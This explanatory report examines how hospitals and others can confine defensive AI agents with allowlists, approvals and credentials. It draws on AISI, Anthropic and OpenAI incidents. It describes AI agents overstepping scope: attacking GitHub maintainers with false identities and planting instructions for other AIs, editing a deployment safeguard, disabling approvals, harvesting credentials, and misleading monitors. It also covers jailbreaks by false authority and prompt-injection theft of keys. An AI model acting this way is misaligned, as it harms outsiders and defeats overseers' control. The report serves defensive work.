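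Six runs out of 141,006 should not be read as a failure rate of one in 23,500, because most of those runs may never have brought a model near a stranger's system, and the first search missed some runs that had internet access. Calculating a useful rate would require counting every occasion on which a model could have attacked an outsider's system, including those on which it did not.

Deliberate tests are a better basis for comparison. In a simulated version of these exercises, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

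A later test, Siren, gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful material just outside. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused such material in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly reduced escape attempts.

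That is a large improvement, and an organisation choosing an agent today should give it more weight than the July incidents. The scenarios were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates don't predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

### How a defender can use the agent's judgement

The evidence supports using an agent's judgment to restrict its access but not to expand it. If the agent judges that a machine probably belongs to a stranger, the hospital loses little by having it stop until a technician has checked. But a judgment that the machine is the hospital's shouldn't give the agent any access that the inventory and the keys don't already allow. Models have too readily mistaken strangers' machines for their own organization's, especially when finishing the task depended on it.

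A second model may not be an independent check if it reads the first model's reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning about a simulation had misled the monitor too. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed and it saw only the instructions, actions and results. A hospital that uses one model to check another's choice of target should therefore consider withholding the first model's reasoning from the second.

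Reminders about scope help, but their effect fades quickly. When researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the same message came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. The hospital could repeat the list of permitted systems before every action, though even with a fresh reminder, Mythos 5 did not stop immediately in 10% of replays.

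## Enforcing the limit, and effects that reach outsiders

Claude Mythos 5 sometimes went out of scope even after a fresh reminder of its limits, so the hospital needs a control outside the model that can block its actions. The hospital can put such controls in several places, and each one catches different mistakes.

| Where the hospital sets the limit | What it stops | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
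| Instructions | Actions the model would avoid if it knew the limit | The model reading the limit as the hospital meant it, and obeying |
| Check on each tool call | Requests for an unlisted operation or target | Every action going through the check, in a form that shows what it will do |
| Human approval | Listed actions that would be unwise tonight | An attentive person with accurate information about the target |
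| Limited credentials | Logins to systems outside the scope | No other passwords or keys within the agent's reach |
| Network allowlist | Connections to any destination not on the list | Correct configuration, and listed destinations that don't lead elsewhere |

### One request through every layer

Suppose the hospital's agent traces the stolen-password attack to the small firm's hijacked web server and tries to break in and delete the attacker's tools, which the hospital forbids. Suppose also that each layer fails in turn, so the agent's request reaches the next one.

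The instructions list the permitted systems and forbid everything else. If the model follows them, it never makes the request. But if the instructions list the permitted systems without forbidding the rest, a model could treat the firm's server as now belonging to the attacker and not off limits.

The request then goes to ordinary software, which compares the operation and the address with the hospital's list and refuses it. This works well if the agent can only fill in a form with an operation and a target, but much less well if it has a general command line, because a request to run a script on a hospital machine doesn't show what the script will contact. Narrow tools avoid this problem, but they make the agent less useful against an attack nobody planned for.

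The agent must also be unable to edit the check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed only the main version to be deployed, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy.

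Suppose the hospital has misconfigured the check so that it sends unknown targets to whoever is on call for approval. A technician who sees the request "remove attacker's tools from attack server" at three in the morning will quite likely press yes. She would probably refuse if the screen showed that the server belonged to an outside company that hadn't consented. That information should come from the hospital's records, because an agent that has misjudged a target will also describe it wrongly. The agent shouldn't control the approval settings either. In another replay, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available action across its connected accounts and switched off approval for individual actions.

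Even if the technician presses yes, the agent can't log in to the firm's server, because its keys work only on hospital machines. But an exploit can get in without a login, so limited credentials do nothing to stop this request. They help more with systems such as the laboratory's, where the agent might otherwise log in with a valid password.

Limited credentials also fail to restrict an agent that can find other keys, and many networks have passwords saved in settings files. When a user asked Astra why notifications were arriving twice, the model took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. OpenAI found that Astra's replays drew more flags than Sol's for credential searches, but fewer overall.

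The allowlist is the last layer. The firm's address isn't on it, so the firewall drops the connection and the exploit never arrives. This layer's great advantage is that it works whatever the agent's reasons are. But a firewall that filters only by destination can't distinguish one operation from another. If the hospital lists a laboratory server so that the agent can read its logs, an exploit sent to the same port will also get through. And if the list uses IP addresses, an entry for a content delivery network will also allow connections to other companies' websites on the same server.

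Changing firewall rules is part of a defensive agent's job, but if it can edit the firewall that confines it, it can open its own way out. The hospital could let the agent add blocks but never remove them, with a timer to lift each block. It would be safer to put the agent's own traffic behind a second firewall that only people can change.

Configuration errors happen even in organisations that specialise in this. One such error gave the models a head start in AISI's hardest cyber range, although Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that internet access stayed off throughout. When AISI used frontier models to test its research platform, it found an isolation error that let an agent raise its privileges and reach data it had no permission to see. AISI has since fixed the isolation error.

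Isolation can also fail when the agents inside it attack it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the agents behind the July breach of Hugging Face had broken out of an internal OpenAI security test. It also reports that in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. Under the hospital's rule, reading those files would be out of scope even if the agent changed nothing.

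### A university network under human supervision

Instructions can be enough when people watch closely. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had agents and human testers work on a large university's live computer science networks. The scope covered about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (sections of the network), seven open to the public and five accessible only through the university's private connection.

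The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for security flaws, and told them to stay within the scope and avoid destructive actions. The researchers also ran six existing agent set-ups and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents. The better version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. It came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that rewarded both difficulty and severity.

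While the agents worked, a member of the research team constantly watched their actions and could end the session, for example if an agent turned towards a forbidden machine. One of the university's IT staff monitored the network's logs and equipment, and could notice problems the researcher might miss, such as a permitted scan slowing down a service that other people needed. Lin and colleagues warn that large scans can degrade critical services much as a deliberate flood of traffic does.

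No agent went out of scope, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Two of the eight agent set-ups refused the task and a third stalled early, so only five got far enough to report any flaws. If each of those five had the same independent chance of going out of scope, that chance could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Some of the five also finished quickly. OpenAI's Codex stopped within 20 minutes, whereas ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours. The models date from 2025, and newer ones can do much more with an open network.

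Constant supervision would also be hard to afford. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, versus $60 for a professional tester. If the supervisor earned the tester's rate, the supervised agent would cost $78 an hour. One person might supervise several agents, but ARTEMIS alone had up to eight sub-agents working at once. Live supervision makes sense for a Sunday exploit test at the hospital, but much less for an agent that reads logs and isolates workstations day and night.

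### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI didn't limit the agents' network access or supervise them live when it compared two cyber ranges in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, in which each agent had to break into simulated networks and retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the permitted networks and listed several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

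AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and the researchers wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. For the same reason, they switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. The worst sequence was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to harm everyone who installs it. A Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless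 and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer rejected the code.

The agent also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code by sending them messages and files. It planted instructions for other AI systems to pick up. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

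GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. It used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside network services. It also connected a server in its test environment to the public internet. The server held attack code meant for the range. OpenAI says the arrangement didn't work and that there is no evidence any real system contacted the server for that purpose.

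On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI attributes 17 actions to Mythos 5 and both of the others to a single run of Sol. That leaves nine of the ten affected runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Out-of-scope actions |
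|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent. A gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time if the two models were equally likely to leave the scope and the runs were independent. The runs weren't independent, because agents picked up what earlier agents had left behind, so one bad run could make the next one worse. The figures show that Mythos 5 behaved worse in this test, but they don't reliably indicate how often either model would leave its scope elsewhere.

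### Why the agents left the range

AISI thinks the agents were basically trying to complete the task. Although nobody had told them to deceive anyone, deception was one of the methods they tried. AISI lists several factors that made this more likely.

Some prompts mistakenly implied that the task had no solution within the intended scope. AISI has good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

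The hospital could easily give its agent a task that is impossible within its scope without noticing. Suppose it tells the agent to stop the stolen-password attack for good. The agent can block the small firm's server, but the attacker can move to another, and removing the attacker's tools from the first server would require entering it, which is outside the agent's scope. The agent could stay within its scope if the hospital instead asked it to keep the attacker out of the hospital's accounts and report where the attack came from. AISI is adding checks that its own tasks have a permitted solution.

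The instructions also didn't tell the agents not to use the open internet for this purpose or not to manipulate people. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. This is a fair criticism of the test, since the agents arguably broke no stated rule, at least where they acted on systems the prompt didn't mention. But the hospital's rule forbids anything its list leaves out, so an agent that assumes it may do whatever it hasn't been told not to do is unsuitable there, whatever the reason for the test's wording.

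AISI also blames the agents' open internet access and its own monitoring, which wasn't designed to watch the evaluation in real time. It had accepted the risk of internet access with older models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separated the agents from AISI's other systems. The agents left the range through a connection AISI had given them.

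AISI asks readers to interpret these findings cautiously. It saw a small number of events, under unusual conditions and in configurations the public can't use. It also couldn't be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and the evidence was mixed. The technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), says the activity targeted "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". This wording leaves open whether the agents knew their targets were real.

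That uncertainty matters a lot for judging the model, but it makes almost no difference to someone who receives a malicious file. AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) instead calls the model's alignment the primary way to prevent misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer. The two positions are compatible because OpenAI is concerned with a product that millions of people use for unpredictable tasks, and no single allowlist would suit them all. A hospital knows which systems its agent needs, so it has little reason to rely mainly on the model's good behaviour.

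Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, points out that OpenAI's monitoring runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action until it has been checked, so harm can occur before anyone is alerted. A late alarm is tolerable when the agent has isolated a workstation, because staff can reconnect it, but not when a message has already persuaded somebody to run malicious code.

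### The simulated follow-up with GPT-6 Astra

AISI then simulated the same kind of situation so that it could study the behaviour without endangering anyone. The agent faced a hard security challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. Other language models simulated the results of every command, including responses from websites and people. As before, the cyber classifiers were off.

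Astra often attacked simulated projects outside its task. It wrote malicious contributions and sometimes built trust with harmless ones first. It also used invented identities to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

The published percentages look inconsistent:

| Source | What it counts | What the instructions allowed | Astra's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card, 3 September | Attack behaviour of this kind | Internet not mentioned | 60 of 499, or 12.0% |
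| OpenAI's system card, 3 September | Attack behaviour of this kind | Internet explicitly forbidden | 2 of 500, or 0.4% |
| AISI's results of 28 September, in Help Net Security | Completed supply-chain attacks | Before AISI rewrote the scope | 29.2% |
| AISI's results of 28 September, in Help Net Security | Completed supply-chain attacks | Only listed, local systems | "Occasionally" |

The increase from 12.0% to 29.2% most likely comes from using different runs, perhaps in situations that were more likely to provoke out-of-scope behaviour. The system card mentions a subset of such runs. A change in what the researchers counted is unlikely to explain the increase, because requiring a completed attack should, if anything, lower the rate. The second figure also can't be a recount of the same samples, because no whole number out of 499 rounds to 29.2%. Averaging the two figures would therefore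 be a mistake, and neither estimates how often Astra would do this in ordinary work.

Both sets of results do show that clearer instructions reduce the behaviour. In the system card's figures, a sentence or two forbidding internet access cut it about thirtyfold, but it still occurred in one run in 250. At that rate, a hospital that ran 1,000 such tasks would expect four attacks, although it would rarely give its agent tasks so likely to provoke them.

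In the subset of runs most likely to provoke scope violations, Astra's written reasoning addressed scope every time, but the model still often exceeded it. Its failures therefore had little to do with forgetting the scope. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified some attacks on the grounds that they weren't dangerous or that nobody had prohibited them.

Astra also asked for permission in 81% of cases, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases Astra went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after writing in its reasoning that they were probably automated. A human contractor might also take "use your best judgement" as a kind of permission, so the test may be a little harsh. The hospital can avoid the problem by having software check for approval before it releases an action, rather than leaving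 the model to interpret replies. Each approval should be a signed record for one action on one target. If the only response is silence or an out-of-office message, the action should stay blocked.

Whether Astra was worse than its predecessor depends on the test. AISI found completed attacks in 6.3% of Sol's runs and none of GPT-5.5's. But in one of OpenAI's tests, according to Gooding, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Skill may explain part of the difference in completed attacks, since a supply-chain attack takes many steps and a weaker model could try one and fail. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because AISI also found that Astra attempted a range of unsanctioned activities more often. A hospital choosing between the models shouldn't rely on either result alone.

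The greatest uncertainty is whether Astra knew it was in a simulation. It often considered the possibility and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But Mythos 5 wrongly convinced itself that the real internet was simulated, so a model's statement that a target is fake is weak reassurance. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

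### What an allowlist would have stopped in July

In the July incident, AISI could have limited the agents to the range alone. It could also have added GitHub to the allowlist, because many security tools are available there. The two lists would have had very different effects on the actions AISI described:

| Action | Only the range on the list | The range and GitHub on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing malicious code to a GitHub project | Stopped | Not stopped |
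| Creating false identities on GitHub | Stopped | Perhaps hindered, if a new account needs an outside email address |
| Sending people files through a transfer service | Stopped | Stopped |
| Planting instructions for other AI systems | Stopped | Stopped only if the agent planted them somewhere else |
| Leaving notes for other agents on GitHub | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Registering with outside network services | Stopped | Stopped |
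| Exposing a server to the public internet | Stopped | Stopped, because the connection used an outside service |

One more allowlist entry would have allowed the most serious action of the incident. People usually add a site to an allowlist because the agent needs something from it, but sites that supply code to the public often accept it from anyone.

AISI could have avoided the choice by copying the tools to a server inside the range, so that the agents could download them without connecting to GitHub. But somebody would have had to guess which tools the agents would need, and a test with a fixed set of tools is a less realistic measure of what an attacker could do. The hospital is in an easier position because it isn't trying to find out how dangerous its agent can be.

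### Effects through permitted channels

The hospital's agent can harm outsiders through connections it is allowed to make. For example, an agent with permission to download from a public package registry such as PyPI may also be able to upload to it, as Mythos 5 did with its malicious package in Anthropic's tests. The hospital should keep its own copy of the packages it uses and let the agent read only from that copy. The drawback is that a person has to fetch any new package the agent needs during an attack, which might take half an hour.

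Software updates can spread an agent's mistake to outsiders even if the agent has no internet access. Suppose the hospital maintains a program that thirty clinics use to send referrals, and the clinics' computers fetch the latest version from a hospital server every night. The agent repairs a flaw in the program and a technician approves the patch, but the new version rejects referrals with attachments. By morning, all thirty clinics have it. An allowlist for the agent's outgoing connections wouldn't prevent this, because the agent changed only a hospital server and the clinics' computers made the connections.

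Shared warnings work in a similar way. The hospital might send the addresses of suspected attackers to forty neighbouring hospitals, whose firewalls block them automatically. If the agent mistakes an appointment-reminder company for an attacker, the hospital's own block expires after an hour, but the other forty last as long as their owners have decided. The hospital has no authority to lift those blocks, even though it rated the action as easy to reverse.

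The hospital could deal with some of this by recording what depends on each of its machines. Let D(*x*) be the set of outside systems that automatically take software, data or instructions from machine *x*. The agent may change *x* without approval only if it has no such dependants:

D(*x*) = ∅

The symbol ∅ means the empty set. This condition would supplement the checks on operation, target and authority. For the referral server, D contains thirty clinics, so the agent would have to send the patch to one volunteer clinic first and wait for a person to release it to the rest. The condition is only as reliable as the record. It is also deliberately strict, because it would restrict even the many server changes that affect none of the systems using the server. The hospital might relax it for changes it has already tried many times.

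A list of permitted destinations is harder to apply to people than to machines. The agent needs email to warn the laboratory about an infected machine, so the hospital's mail server has to be on the list. Suppose the agent emails the laboratory's night technician, says that the results server is infected, and asks him to shut it down. The agent is wrong, but he does so, and the laboratory loses a night's work. The agent had no permission to shut down that server without approval, and technical controls would have blocked it from doing so, but it got the same result by asking the technician.

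In July, careful people limited the damage. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI admits that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance. Gooding thinks this divides the work unfairly, because the agent's operator benefits from its initiative while a volunteer who knows nothing about the task has to work out whether a contribution is an attack. The hospital shouldn't count the laboratory technician's scepticism as one of its safeguards, particularly as he has good reason to trust a message from the hospital.

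The permission therefore needs a separate entry for messages. The agent could send a fixed notice with the machine's name, the evidence of infection, a telephone number and a statement that an automated system wrote it. A person at the hospital would have to read any message that asks an outsider to change a system, run a file or reveal a password before the agent sends it. That delay could let an infection spread further through the laboratory, so the two organisations should agree beforehand which notices the night technician will act on and whom he must call first.

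## How defensive tools and permissions are turned to attack

A hospital with good intentions can harm outsiders when its agent makes a mistake. Attackers do so on purpose, using agents built for defence or permissions that somebody gave in good faith. They have four main routes, and a limit on targets works much better against some than others:

| Route | Example | Does a limit on targets block it? |
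|---|---|---|
| False authority | A spy tells an AI agent that he works for a security firm and is testing a bank | Yes, if whoever enforces the limit checks the bank's consent and controls the agent's connections |
| Transferable knowledge | An agent finds a flaw in the hospital's copy of a program that thousands of other organisations run | No. The agent can't attack the others, but somebody else can use what it found |
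| Takeover | An intruder steals the agent's passwords or feeds it false evidence | Not on the systems the agent may act on, though it often protects everyone else's |
| Removal of the limit | A criminal runs a copy of a testing tool with the checks taken out | No |

### Spies who posed as a security firm

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

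The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

Claude's training should have made it refuse this work, but the operators got around that by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude it was doing defensive testing. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or trying a password, that individually looked innocent. A claim of authority also strongly influenced the models in the website experiments, but here the websites belonged to real victims.

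Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from scanning to breaking in and which stolen data to keep. In one example from the company's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and exploiting it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. That allows a rough check on the human share of the time:

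lowest human share = 2 / (240 + 2) ≈ 0.8%

highest human share = 10 / (60 + 10) ≈ 14%

The estimate is plausible as a measure of labour, but it leaves out the time people spent building the attack software. It is also a poor measure of who was in charge, because a person who picks the bank and approves the break-in has made the most important decisions, even if that took ten minutes.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers doubted the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Some told journalists that agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input and weren't much better at automating attacks than decades-old tools. Others suspected the claim was marketing, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Anthropic has a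 commercial interest in its model seeming powerful, and only Anthropic can see the full records. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second".

The doubt about what agents can do is less justified now. By April 2026, two models had completed a simulated 32-step intrusion from start to finish in AISI's tests, though only on small, weakly defended networks (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't settle what happened in September 2025, when the models were weaker. Anthropic itself reports that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance claiming to have found passwords that didn't work, so the spies had to check everything.

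The spies got an agent to attack strangers' systems by claiming to work for a security firm. A check for the targets' consent would have been much harder to fool, because the spies couldn't easily have produced signed consent from 30 organisations. Dividing the attack into small tasks wouldn't have helped them either, because scanning a bank's server without the bank's consent is out of scope even if the scan looks innocent.

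An AI company can reliably limit an agent's targets only if it runs the agent's tools itself and all of the agent's traffic passes through its network. The spy group GTG-1002 had Claude send commands to the group's own testing machines, which then connected to the victims. Anthropic could refuse to answer or close the accounts, but it had no firewall to block those connections. The group could also have hidden a victim's identity by using a false name in its instructions. Many honest customers would dislike sending all of the agent's traffic through the AI company. A hospital, for example, would have to let an outside company carry traffic to its most sensitive machines.

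### A flaw in one copy is a flaw in every copy

A check on consent does nothing about an attacker who starts with systems he may lawfully test. The hospital's firewall runs the same software as thousands of other firewalls, and anyone can buy one. The argument that this defeats a limit on targets goes as follows:

1. An organisation may look for flaws in its own copy of a program.
2. Other organisations run the same program, with the same flaws.
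3. An exploit that works on one copy will work on most others with little change.
4. Somebody who has the exploit can reach the other copies.
5. So an agent that never leaves its owner's systems can produce the means to attack everyone else's.

Some software licences forbid taking a program apart, but a vendor can rarely tell when a customer has done so. A flaw found in one organisation's copy of widely used software also exists in other organisations' copies, but many other weaknesses are not shared in this way. A guessable password on one hospital's firewall, for example, reveals nothing about the firewall at the next hospital. An outsider can't use a shared flaw against equipment they can't connect to, but firewalls and remote-access systems have to be reachable from the internet to do their job.

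Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude agents to search security and network equipment for unknown flaws. The agents loaded the equipment's software into an analysis tool, guessed at a flaw, wrote an exploit, and revised it until it worked on copies in the group's own laboratory. One such process produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Separately, the group tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at several governments, though Anthropic doesn't report that these attempts succeeded. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude and his own test set-up to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and it worked on at least four victims' sites.

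The hospital's permission rule would have allowed every step in the laboratory. It excluded only the attacks on governments, which a different agent or a person with the exploit on a memory stick could carry out.

The usual reply is that finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers. If the hospital reports a flaw to the firewall's maker, one patch can protect every customer, including those that don't use AI agents. An attacker who knows about the same flaw has to exploit it one victim at a time, and can't use it against victims who have installed the patch. The argument is strong when the finder reports the flaw promptly, the maker can patch it and customers install the patch, but it weakens when any of these steps fails.

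Some people who find flaws both report and exploit them. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. He also appeared to read other people's bounty reports for help with his attacks.

Repairs also take skill and time. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* mentions research in which fairly advanced models, working without human guidance, struggled to repair a flaw completely or added new ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties after they were overwhelmed by worthless AI-written reports. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the maintainers now also receive more reports of real flaws than they did before AI. These reports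 help curl's users only if the maintainers can keep up with them.

Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old version of the program with the new one, and the public notice of a flaw may be enough by itself. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a demonstration in which a user pasted links to a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, and asked for an exploit. The version of GPT-5.5 for vetted users wrote one and tested it on a vulnerable server it had built, while the ordinary version refused the request.

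Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, calculated that attackers took five days on average to start exploiting a flaw after its patch came out, among flaws first exploited in 2023. The figure for 2018 and 2019 was 63 days. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches put the median time to fully fix flaws in internet-facing equipment such as firewalls at 32 days, and organisations had fixed only about 54% of those flaws over the year. The two studies cover different flaws, but taken together they suggest that a typical organisation stayed open to a working attack for something like 27 days:

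days exposed = days until patched − days until exploited = 32 − 5 = 27

Both figures predate the strongest models, which can speed up attackers and defenders alike. Attackers have probably gained more so far, because an agent can write an exploit overnight while a hospital still has to wait for a quiet hour to restart its firewall. The reply about disclosure therefore holds for organisations that patch quickly, but each newly published flaw endangers slower ones until they patch it. Just Security lists regional utilities, healthcare providers and volunteer software maintainers among those already struggling to keep up.

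The hospital still has good reason to test its own firewall, since other people are testing theirs. But the permission should cover what happens to a finding as well as which machines the agent may test. The hospital could keep exploits on a separate test network, record who opens them, report each flaw to the maker within a day or two and delete the exploit once a patch is in place. These steps guard against leaks and careless staff, but they don't restrain an organisation that bought the firewall to learn how to attack other people's.

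### Taking over the defender's agent

An intruder in a hospital's network may not need an exploit if he can use the hospital's defensive AI agent. To close the hospital for a day, he could have the agent revoke every doctor's account, using an operation that the hospital itself listed as defensive.

An attacker could mislead the agent or steal its credentials, and the permission rule limits the attacker much more in the first case. A misled agent still has to send each request through the hospital's checks, so the attacker gets only listed operations on listed systems, and a cap on the number of isolations still applies. An attacker who steals the credentials and uses them from another machine bypasses the checks and can do whatever the credentials allow. That may include erasing workstations, even if the agent uses the account only to isolate them.

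*Accountable partial understanding* compares misleading an agent with deceiving a colleague. To deceive a person, an attacker usually has to contact them, and organisations train their staff to be suspicious. An agent constantly reads log entries, documents and web pages, so anyone who can add text to them may be able to influence it. People also tend to say when they are unsure, whereas a model may sound equally confident whether its evidence is good or bad.

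A Russian-speaking criminal group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, used this method on a company that sells AI services and had an automated system for evaluating software in a sealed environment. The group planted instructions in material the system handled, and the system disclosed the credentials it held, including the company's keys for several AI providers. The group then used those keys instead of its own to run its attacks, and went on to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with similar techniques. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also mention the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, in which intruders used victims' AI agents to help steal data.

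These cases show that attackers look for agents with access and know how to use them. The agents weren't defending hospital networks, though, so the cases don't show how often takeovers of defensive agents succeed. Security products also attract attackers because of their access. The Chinese-speaking group put sustained effort into one major product that detects intrusions, and found several previously unknown flaws in it. Such products often have high privileges on every machine they protect, and a defensive agent would too.

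A limit on targets can't prevent a takeover, because everything the intruder wants may lie within the limit. It does cap the damage. If the hospital's agent can reach 5,000 machines, one takeover puts all 5,000 at risk. If ten separate agents cover 500 each, it puts 10% of them at risk:

share at risk = 500 / 5,000 = 10%

Dividing the machines among ten agents gives little protection if one supervising agent can command all ten, or if they all share a password. The division also makes defence clumsier, because an attack that moves from one group of machines to another would involve two agents, neither of which would see all of it.

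Credentials that expire within minutes and work only from the agent's own machine would be less useful to a thief. The hospital could also require two people to approve any addition to the agent's list of systems, so that one stolen administrator account isn't enough to extend it. An intruder who misleads the agent doesn't need its password or a longer list. The best protection against this is to require a person's approval for the operations that would do the most harm.

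### Tools that run without their limits

Criminals can run their own copy of a defender's tool instead of taking over somebody's agent. The best-known example, Cobalt Strike, is older than today's AI. Raphael Mudge released it in 2012, and it lets professional testers imitate a skilled intruder. It controls machines they have broken into and helps them move to others. Its maker sells it under licence and screens the buyers, but buyers run the software on their own computers, so criminals could obtain a copy and remove the licence check. Ransomware gangs came to use cracked copies routinely.

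In 2023 Microsoft, a healthcare security group and Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, obtained a US court order to cut off servers that ran cracked copies of the tool. Microsoft linked ransomware that relied on those copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 a British-led police operation took offline 593 of the 690 internet addresses it had flagged. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% over two years. That is a success, but it came more than a decade after the tool's release, and the cracked copies still in circulation work as well as before.

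Tools for AI-driven testing have spread to criminals faster, partly because many are free and public from the start. Even GTG-1002, a state-backed group, relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that public frameworks such as PentAGI, which directs AI agents through a penetration test, gave much the same setup to anyone who downloaded them. GTG-50020 and the French-speaking activist both used such frameworks.

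GTG-50020 kept a scope file for each target. Honest testers use such files to record what a client has agreed to, but the group's files named its victims, and its software sent out agents to search and attack them. A scope file therefore restrains an agent only if someone other than the attacker controls its contents. Separately, the group ran an open-source testing platform against live websites, with exploitation switched on.

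If a limit is part of software that users run on their own machines, a programmer can delete it. A limit can stay in place if it runs on a server the user doesn't control, as with AWS's testing agent, which checks a customer's domains before it starts. Most testing frameworks still need a language model, and the strongest models run on their developers' servers, so a developer can cut an attacker off. Attackers have got round this by using stolen API keys. A French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on other people's keys, mixing his requests with theirs so that his activity appeared to be theirs.

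Models that anyone can download remove even this control. Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry most about advanced attacks that use such a model running on private computers, where no AI company or cloud provider could see or stop them.

### Restricting the strongest models to vetted defenders

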